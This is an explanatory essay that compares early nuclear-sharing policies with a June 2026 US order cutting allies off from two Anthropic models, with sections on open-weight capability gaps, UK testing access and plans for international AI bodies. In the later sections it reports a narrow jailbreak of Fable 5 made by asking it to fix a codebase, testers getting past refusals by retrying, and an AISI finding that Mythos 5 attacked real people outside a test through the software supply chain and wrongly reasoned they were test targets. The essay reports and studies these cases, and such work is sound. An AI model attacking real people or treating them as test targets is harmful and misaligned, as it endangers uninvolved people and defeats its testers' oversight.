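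Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. After he died in 1953, they did become more willing to negotiate, but they rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual surveillance flights in 1955 and inspections to check a nuclear test ban in 1957. In 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, which did not threaten their military secrets. The trade-off explains this pattern better than Stalin alone does. But the pattern is imperfect evidence about 1946, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union had its own bombs and its leaders were deciding how much to reveal about them.

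## American offers after 1953: civil reactors, weapon locks and missile defence

After the talks of 1946 failed, American presidents made narrower offers. Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries civil reactors, John Kennedy's officials told the Soviet Union that they were locking their warheads, and Ronald Reagan promised Moscow a defence against missiles. Each time, the Americans meant to share something useful or protective and withhold whatever would help another country fight a nuclear war, which could work only if the first could be separated from the second.

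### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, Eisenhower proposed an International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give it some of their uranium and fissile material, which it would guard and supply for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower presented the plan as a way around the deadlock of 1946, because countries could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of a worldwide inspection system.

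He also saw a military advantage, because material given to the agency could not go into bombs and, as he noted in his diary, the United States could spare two or three times as much as the Soviet Union. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) describes a related hope in a lecture on the later Non-Proliferation Treaty: that Moscow would compete with Washington in exporting civil programmes and fuel, and so would not build a stockpile large enough for a knockout blow. The lecture also criticises the programme for overlooking the danger from smaller states with only a few weapons.

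The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised much the same problem with his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, in the spring of 1954. He pointed out that the plan would increase the world's supply of bomb material, because reactors make plutonium. Dulles had no ready answer. The same problem had led the Acheson–Lilienthal board to propose international ownership.

Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in August 1954. Under the new law, the government could supply reactors, fuel and training to a country that signed an agreement not to use them for any military purpose. The United States offered to pay half the cost of research reactors, which are small reactors for experiments and training. At first it supplied fuel with no more than 20 percent uranium-235, too dilute for a practical bomb. This applied the board's idea of denaturing. Later the United States also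 exported weapon-grade fuel for some research reactors.

The largest release of information came in August 1955, at a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans flew in a working research reactor and displayed it. Governments published years of secret work on reactor design and materials, along with the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States kept its methods of enriching uranium secret, but it helped publish plutonium extraction, an essential step in the other route to a bomb and one the board had classed as dangerous.

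The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not divert its help to weapons. It never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower described, because most countries preferred to deal directly with a supplier. India's chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, led the opposition to strict controls, arguing that they would fall on countries that needed help and spare those that already had bombs. The agency did not adopt its first general inspection rules until 1961, and those covered only smaller reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964 and to plutonium extraction plants in 1966. By then the United States had been signing nuclear agreements for more than ten years, relying on the recipient's promise and on whatever checks each agreement allowed.

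### India's test of 1974

India's case shows the weakness of a promise without inspection. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water to run it. Both governments required India to use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither secured a right to inspect. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. India then built a plant to extract plutonium, using an American firm's designs and a process the United States had declassified. American laboratories also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers.

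CIRUS, a research reactor, could make enough plutonium for a bomb in less than a year. It produced 40 megawatts of heat, and a reactor of its type makes a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so 250 days at full power would yield about nine kilograms. India reportedly used about six kilograms in the device it exploded under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The Americans had warned India in 1970 that they would not accept this reading of the heavy-water contract. But they had spent years promoting nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas, and the contract did not define peaceful use. Inspectors could have reported that plutonium had left the plant, but they could not have settled whether the promise allowed such a test.

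Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States began to require inspection of all of a customer's nuclear plants, including those it had obtained elsewhere, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had kept its weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like Britain fifty years earlier, India got better terms after it had shown that it could manage without them.

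### Whether civil help leads to weapons

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share civil nuclear technology, materials or know-how. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is free of the risk of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

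A government already considering a bomb has good reason to seek civil nuclear agreements, so the agreements behind this result may partly reflect an existing interest in weapons. Agreements also vary widely in what they deliver. Nicholas Miller points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that more than twenty countries in the data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

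Miller, also a political scientist, counted power reactors instead. Twenty-eight countries built or inherited them between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing a weapon. Seventeen countries pursued a weapon after 1954. Only five of these had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Historians still dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

He then compared countries year by year. In the table, a country counts as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction, except in the second row, which counts only operating reactors.

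| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same chance, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Chance that a country pursuing weapons faced US sanctions in a given year | 29% | 8.9% |

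Rich industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs, which may explain why the first row seems to support the usual fear. When Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had about 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine statistical models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was slightly negative, and in none was it clearly different from zero.

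The 0.51 percent in the first row represents about four countries starting weapons programmes over 780 country-years, and the 0.17 percent in the second represents one. Miller acknowledges that a real effect is hard to detect when events are this rare. His data are stronger evidence against the idea that power reactors commonly lead to bombs than against a modest effect.

Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign firms, known sites and inspectors give intelligence agencies more to watch. This fits the last two rows of the table, although the intelligence figures come only from assessments the government has chosen to declassify. A country that depends on imported fuel also has more to lose by seeking a bomb.

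Sweden is his most instructive example. It planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s it was using American heavy water, and using it to make a bomb would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Engineers then found that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb, kept the price of that fuel low and made inspections a condition of supply, and Sweden came to depend on American fuel.

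Taiwan had a weapons programme when it began building power reactors in the 1970s. When its officials discussed American demands over its nuclear work in 1977, most concluded that they had to accept them. They expected reactors to provide half of the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. Washington was also threatening to withdraw aid and military protection.

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while running nuclear energy programmes. France did so before the United States had a strong policy against proliferation. The US government imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other interests seemed more important.

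Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different kinds of help. Miller left out research reactors, but the plutonium for India's first bomb came from one. He counts India as a country with an energy programme because it was also building a power station. Atoms for Peace began with training and research reactors, so Fuhrmann's broader measure fits its early years better. Miller's results apply more to later years, when suppliers sold large power reactors with inspections and kept control of the fuel.

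That control depends on the United States having something to sell. In a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller warned that American firms were building only a handful of the more than fifty power reactors then under construction, and that Russia had become the dominant exporter. Customers also grow less dependent. In *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, Varnum describes a dispute in which South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and extract plutonium using materials and technology under American controls, while the United States wanted to keep the 1974 terms. The think tank CNAS (2026) judges that the United States and its partners have been relatively successful at preventing proliferation, but it sees new reasons to doubt that this will last.

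### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that someone who seizes it cannot arm it without the code. The Americans developed such locks after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American soldier. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons stationed with NATO forces. Early versions were mechanical combination locks, while later ones used electronics and could disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

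The United States wanted Soviet weapons locked too, since a warhead fired by a rebellious Soviet officer would be as deadly to Americans as one fired on orders, and a lock would not make a bomb more powerful. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider its own. He explained what the device did and why the Americans wanted it, but not how to build one. Soviet forces later used coded locks as well, though it is hard to know how much the speech contributed.

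Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, attributes the mixed results largely to the complexity of the technology. A rival's engineers may need only the idea to build a simple device, but sharing complex systems requires trust and close technical work, which puts both sides' secrets at risk.

Sharing lock designs is risky because a good lock has to sit inside the warhead. A lock on the outside is easy to describe, but a thief with tools and time can get around it. A better lock sits among the parts that arm and fire the weapon, so that anyone trying to reach it would damage those parts. An American adviser who explained this arrangement would reveal how an American warhead works, and perhaps how to defeat the lock on a stolen one. He also could not fit the same lock to a foreign warhead without learning how that warhead worked, which its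 owners would want to hide.

Russia in the 1990s was the most favourable case. American and Soviet scientists had worked together since 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States supplied Russia with secure containers and improved rail cars for moving warheads, and American and Russian laboratories worked together on guarding and counting fissile material. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. Much of this help protected weapons from the outside, so neither side had to show the other the inside of a weapon.

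China asked about permissive action links in the 1990s, but the United States declined to share them. The concern was what China might learn about American designs, not that it would gain a first weapon, since it had possessed hydrogen bombs since 1967. The two countries' laboratories began to cooperate on protecting fissile material, but accusations that China had stolen warhead secrets ended that programme in the late 1990s. Official contact later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Even so, experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

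Pakistan was a harder case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear power and forbids the United States to help such countries make nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that militants might seize a Pakistani warhead. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million on training and equipment to secure the arsenal. Washington withheld permissive action links because some officials thought that sharing them would break the treaty or reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

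Another argument against helping, even when no secret is at risk, is that a lock reduces one danger but may encourage the owner to accept others. A government that trusts its locks may feel free to keep its warheads assembled or hand them to units in the field, where an accident or theft is more likely.

American officials were thus more willing to share what they could describe in general terms or fit around a weapon than what went inside it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI, suggesting that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than cooperating on technical matters.

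### The Reykjavik offer

Reagan went further than any of these programmes by offering to share an entire defensive system. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. In July 1986 he wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposing that any country ready to deploy such a defence should first offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. They met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October.

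Gorbachev offered to halve the long-range nuclear forces of both countries. In return, he wanted both to remain for at least ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan replied that the Soviet Union had nothing to fear from the defence because the United States would share it. He compared the system to gas masks, which people had kept after governments banned poison gas, in case somebody cheated.

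Gorbachev said he could not take seriously Reagan's offer to share SDI, because the United States would not sell his country oil equipment, computer-guided machine tools or even milking machines. He said that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution", and that revolutions did not happen often. Reagan answered that he would have rejected the system himself if he had thought it could not be shared. The National Security Archive has published both the American and the Soviet notes of this exchange.

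Gorbachev's comparison raised a serious doubt about whether the United States would keep Reagan's promise. Washington and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee, and in 1981 and 1982 Reagan had blocked equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A government that restricted machine tools for military reasons would have had to reverse its whole policy to hand over advanced sensors and space weapons. Reagan would also leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could build the system, so his successors and Congress would have had to keep the promise.

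Gorbachev also feared that an American shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's, and a shield stops 90 percent of the warheads fired at its owner. If only the United States had a shield, 100 warheads from a full Soviet attack would get through, but only 10 would get through if the Soviet Union were retaliating after an American first strike. A shield would also protect its owner's own warheads, so a first strike against a shielded side would destroy 90 of them instead of 900.

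| Who has a shield | Victim's warheads that survive the first strike | Warheads that reach the attacker in return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 100 | 100 |
| Only the attacker | 100 | 10 |
| Both sides | 910 | 91 |

If both sides have equally good shields, an attacker faces almost the same retaliation as before. Sharing could therefore have answered the Soviet fear, as Reagan said. But the Soviet Union would have been exposed while only the United States had a shield, and afterwards if the shared version was worse. It would also have had to trust a system whose weaknesses the Americans knew best. The Americans worried that Soviet engineers who received the sensors and software would learn how to defeat them.

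Reagan answered by proposing to abolish the missiles first. Gorbachev asked why anyone would then need the defence, and Reagan again cited the risk of cheating and of a future madman with a bomb. On the second afternoon they nearly agreed to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether tests of the defence had to stay in the laboratory. Nothing in the notes suggests that Reagan was insincere about sharing. His sincerity was of little use to Gorbachev, however, because Reagan was asking him to accept American tests at once in return for technology that did not yet exist.

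In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries signed that treaty in December. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI without deploying a shield.

### Separating protection from danger

What a country could do if it broke its promise depended on what it had received. To obtain plutonium, India needed little more than a research reactor, a published chemical process and trained staff. No design could stop a reactor that ran on natural uranium from producing plutonium. Later suppliers partly separated civil from military use by selling reactors but keeping enrichment and plutonium extraction to themselves. The customer's used fuel still contained plutonium, but the customer could not use it in a bomb without building an extraction plant, which would attract attention.

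The idea of a coded lock could be shared almost entirely separately from knowledge of weapon design. A Soviet engineer who had read McNaughton's speech could use it to make Soviet weapons harder to steal, and for very little else. More detailed help was harder to separate, because the best locks were part of the weapon. Even then, a recipient would have learned about firing circuits but gained no fissile material, so the danger was much smaller than with a reactor.

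Missile defence was dangerous because each side already had missiles. Interceptors would help a country with missiles to strike first, though they would only protect a country without them, so no redesign of the interceptors could have made them purely protective. The two governments would have had to remove the missiles, which required the agreement on disarmament and inspection that they had failed to reach in 1946.

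## The United States cuts its allies off from two AI models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted eighteen days and made no exception for allies, just as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made none for Britain.

Anthropic had released both models that Tuesday, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Fable 5 was a commercial product with safeguards meant to prevent misuse such as hacking. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations, which can use them to look for weaknesses in software.

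### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive, an order that forbids passing technology to foreigners without permission. The order barred every foreign national from using both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Blocking users in other countries would not have satisfied the order, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

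A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

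The British government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore Britain's access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. A letter seen by Reuters called them "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). On 30 June, after a review, the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Brittany Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The department never explained why it had imposed them, as Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

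### What the government withheld, and why

The order withheld the use of two models. Foreign customers had only ever had access through Anthropic's service, without the weights or the training methods, so Anthropic could cut them off in an evening and reconnect them just as quickly. A British firm that had built a product on Fable 5 kept its own software but had learned almost nothing that would help it make a replacement for the model.

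The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting past its safeguards. The technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to block because a programmer trying to repair a flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it both need to find it first.

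Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. They included the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

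Anthropic conceded that no company could prevent every jailbreak and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce and to monitor the model for attacks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no company could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

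Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government published no account of its own. The quick reversal is consistent with a minor flaw, but Anthropic may also have satisfied officials by changing something during the review.

Even a serious jailbreak would not fully explain the order, because Americans could use it just as well. A ban on foreigners makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign spies and criminals. Zafar also notes that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Distrust of the company may have played a part, though the government has not said so.

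### How the allies responded

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met a few days after the order. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the ban a "wake-up call" and, in some respects, "strictly nationalist". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged countries to find other sources of AI.

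European officials promoted the Paris company Mistral as the European Union's only major home-grown competitor in frontier AI. The News International also reported that the German armed forces had rejected contracts with the American data company Palantir, and that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European firms. These decisions are weak evidence of the June order's effect, since governments rarely change military or intelligence suppliers within a week, and the German objection to Palantir concerned control over data. They suggest that France and Germany already wanted to depend less on American technology and that the order gave them another reason to do so.

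Britain asked for an exemption first. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build on American models would always be a step behind. The British government had little to negotiate with, because Washington had not asked for anything. The June order named no condition that Britain could meet to regain access, whereas most of the nuclear offers came with conditions that a country could accept, such as inspections or a promise of peaceful use.

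The G7 governments discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would give countries different levels of access to advanced models. Under such a scheme, allies could at least know in advance which access they would lose in an emergency and what they had to do to keep the rest. But they would still depend on American companies, and probably on the US government's judgment of who counts as trusted.

### How far behind open-weight models are

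The value of withholding a model depends partly on how soon others will have a model as good. Open-weight models are the most important case, because anyone can download their weights.

In July 2026 AISI published its first public measurements of how far these models trail the frontier in hacking ability. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, concentrates on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about twenty machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. On this longer test GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

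AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models were also cheaper, with one attempt on the simulated network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

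The simulated network had no defenders, so these results are better evidence of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-protected company. AISI also warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the latest closed models than they had to match earlier ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models released before them.

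By October the best open-weight model had almost reached the April level. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 171 for the best closed models of October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

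The gap in general ability is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December, counting from the day a public closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score. The gap had been 64 days when that open-weight model came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had found a longer gap for GLM-5.2 in the summer.

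| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, summer 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |

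The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score than Fable 5, came out on 4 November, less than five months after the June cutoff. On 1 December the American company Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which scored at about Fable 5's level. Neither score measures hacking specifically. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, they will match the June abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by about December 2026 or January 2027. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that were already public, so they leave out any lead companies have in unreleased models.

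### Whether the order made sense

When officials heard about the jailbreak, they may not have known how many of Fable 5's abilities it could unlock. If it had given access to all of the model's hacking abilities, criminals and hostile governments could have used them immediately. Because Anthropic ran the model on its own machines, the government could remove the danger in an evening and reverse the decision later. It could not have done this with published weights. Exempting allied countries would have weakened the precaution, since Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people and an attacker could have signed up from Britain.

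An attacker could also have signed up with a false American identity. The argument therefore supports a short suspension for everyone while experts examine the jailbreak. This is roughly what happened in the first two weeks, because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones.

The best argument against the order is that it hindered the people who protect computer systems in allied countries. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Hackers can attack an allied hospital or bank with any model they can download, wherever its developer is based. According to The News International, the order forced about 200 institutions in 15 countries to stop testing Anthropic's frontier model for vulnerabilities.

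Eighteen days is between a twelfth and a seventh of a window of four to seven months. Defenders probably lost less than that, since they could still use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's other models. But a six-month ban could have used up the whole window, and nobody outside the government knew in June how long this one would last.

The United States can also lose information when it shuts out allied testers. In July, after the controls ended, AISI was testing Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise through the software supply chain, meaning software that other people install and trust. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered,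 when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The British testers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, so the results were useful to American developers and their customers. The incident also gives some support to those who would restrict access, because the testers had let a powerful model get close to real targets. A government could address this by requiring all testers, whatever their nationality, to isolate the model properly.

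Allies may also turn to other suppliers. A country that fears another cut-off has good reason to prefer open-weight models, which it can run on its own machines and which no foreign government can switch off. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and by Raschka's measure they are about three months ahead of the best American one. American restrictions could therefore push allies towards Chinese technology. In the 1960s and 1970s, American control of reactor fuel gave Washington influence over Sweden and Taiwan because both had come to depend on that fuel. Access to AI models could give it similar influence, but only if allies trust the supply enough to depend on it. The complaints of June 2026 show that some leaders doubted its reliability, but not how many customers switched.

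### Britain's access to new models since September

AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but it had no such access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Oral (2026) adds in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first.

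*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British officials feared Washington would become the only government to review frontier models. This would have been a particular problem because the Trump administration had not published its AI security framework, so allies could not see how it judged whether a model was safe.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who gave as the reason "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously kept AISI from testing models before their release. But Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September,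 two days before Politico's report. A tester who has to wait for American agencies to finish their review may therefore see a model only when the public does, too late to have any problems fixed before release.

The White House withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American developers can now give AISI early access again without going against the administration's wishes, but they do not have to. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count seventeen days without access and point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on their goodwill, and changing that would take legislation.

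The British government has also looked for support elsewhere. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI as the White House reversed its position. On 13 October Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks and abilities of frontier models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. However, neither country can give the other access to an American model.

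A British law requiring companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially supplied only to Americans. If an American company did want to sell a model in Britain but the US government forbade it to share the model, the company would have to give up the British market or defy its own government.

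## Plans for an international AI authority modelled on the nuclear ones

When Britain lost early access to American models in September 2026, it had no international body to appeal to, because none has power over frontier AI. Researchers have proposed several such bodies, and many of the designs draw on the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe took from 1946

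Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 study for people who may have to control other powerful technologies, including AI. They chose the nuclear case because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. They suggested the campaign of 1920 to 1945 to put aviation under international control as the next best comparison.

They draw nine lessons. The most encouraging is that in the right circumstances a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy. Its supporters will have different reasons for backing it, and some may have to be realists, who judge a policy by its effect on their own state's power. One such realist, General Groves, wanted to keep the American monopoly but still signed the letter recommending the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

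Most of the other lessons are warnings. Secrecy will be central and may do harm. The public will have a strong influence even when poorly informed. Technical experts can shape the proposals, but opponents will call them politically naive. Governments will mostly improvise, guided by domestic politics, short-term aims and bad information. A workable scheme is hard to agree on, and a country that tries for one can lose strategic or technological ground. Henry Wallace saw such a risk for the Soviet Union in 1946, when the United States wanted the Soviets to reveal their uranium deposits before it gave up any bombs.

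Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the failure of the talks, because it is a single case and one large shock might have changed the result. They think readers can learn more from how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to news.

They also list ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas governments paid for and controlled nuclear research. AI is already economically valuable in many countries, and the field is easier to enter. Its dangers are harder to picture than an explosion. Accidents are probably harder to prevent too, because AI, unlike a bomb, is a complex system that adapts.

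Another difference is that extra nuclear weapons add little to a state's security once it can retaliate after any attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe could see no similar plateau for AI. This makes an agreement harder, since a government that always gains from a better model has no obvious point at which to accept a limit.

In 1946 governments had just come through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. They may have to decide how to control AI before it causes any such visible disaster. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers knew more about one another and had more interests in common than the United States and the Soviet Union did then.

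One item on the list is out of date. In 2021 they described AI technology as broadly held and public, unlike the heavily guarded nuclear secrets. The leading companies now keep their weights and training methods secret, so AI is closer to the nuclear case than it was. But open-weight models have been matching closed ones within months, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb.

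### A laboratory, a club or a halt

The simplest way to compare the proposals is by what each would have countries pool and what it would forbid.

The AI proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority, the international owner proposed in 1946, is a single laboratory with exclusive rights to the most advanced AI work. Hatz describes a 2024 article by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revives the idea of international control. They concede that states would have to give up much of their sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may make something on that scale necessary.

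In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international laboratory that alone could develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human abilities in all kinds of tasks. The consortium's members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves, but companies could still build AI for particular tasks. CERN, the European physics laboratory to which such plans are often compared, has no exclusive rights, and any country may build its own particle accelerator.

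An exclusive laboratory would end the race between companies, though governments might continue it inside the laboratory by competing over staff, secrets and where to put the machines. The 1946 board wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries, so that no host could get far ahead by seizing the one on its soil. This doesn't work well for AI, because any country hosting a copy of the laboratory's weights could seize it and have a finished system the same day. Spreading copies among several countries would give more hosts that opportunity and give thieves more places to try. Hausenloy and colleagues left to others the questions of political feasibility and detailed rules for enforcing the ban.

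Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which Hatz also summarises, proposes a club of states and takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and acting together to deny essential inputs, above all advanced chips, to states that stay outside. They would pool their rules and their control over supply but keep their own companies.

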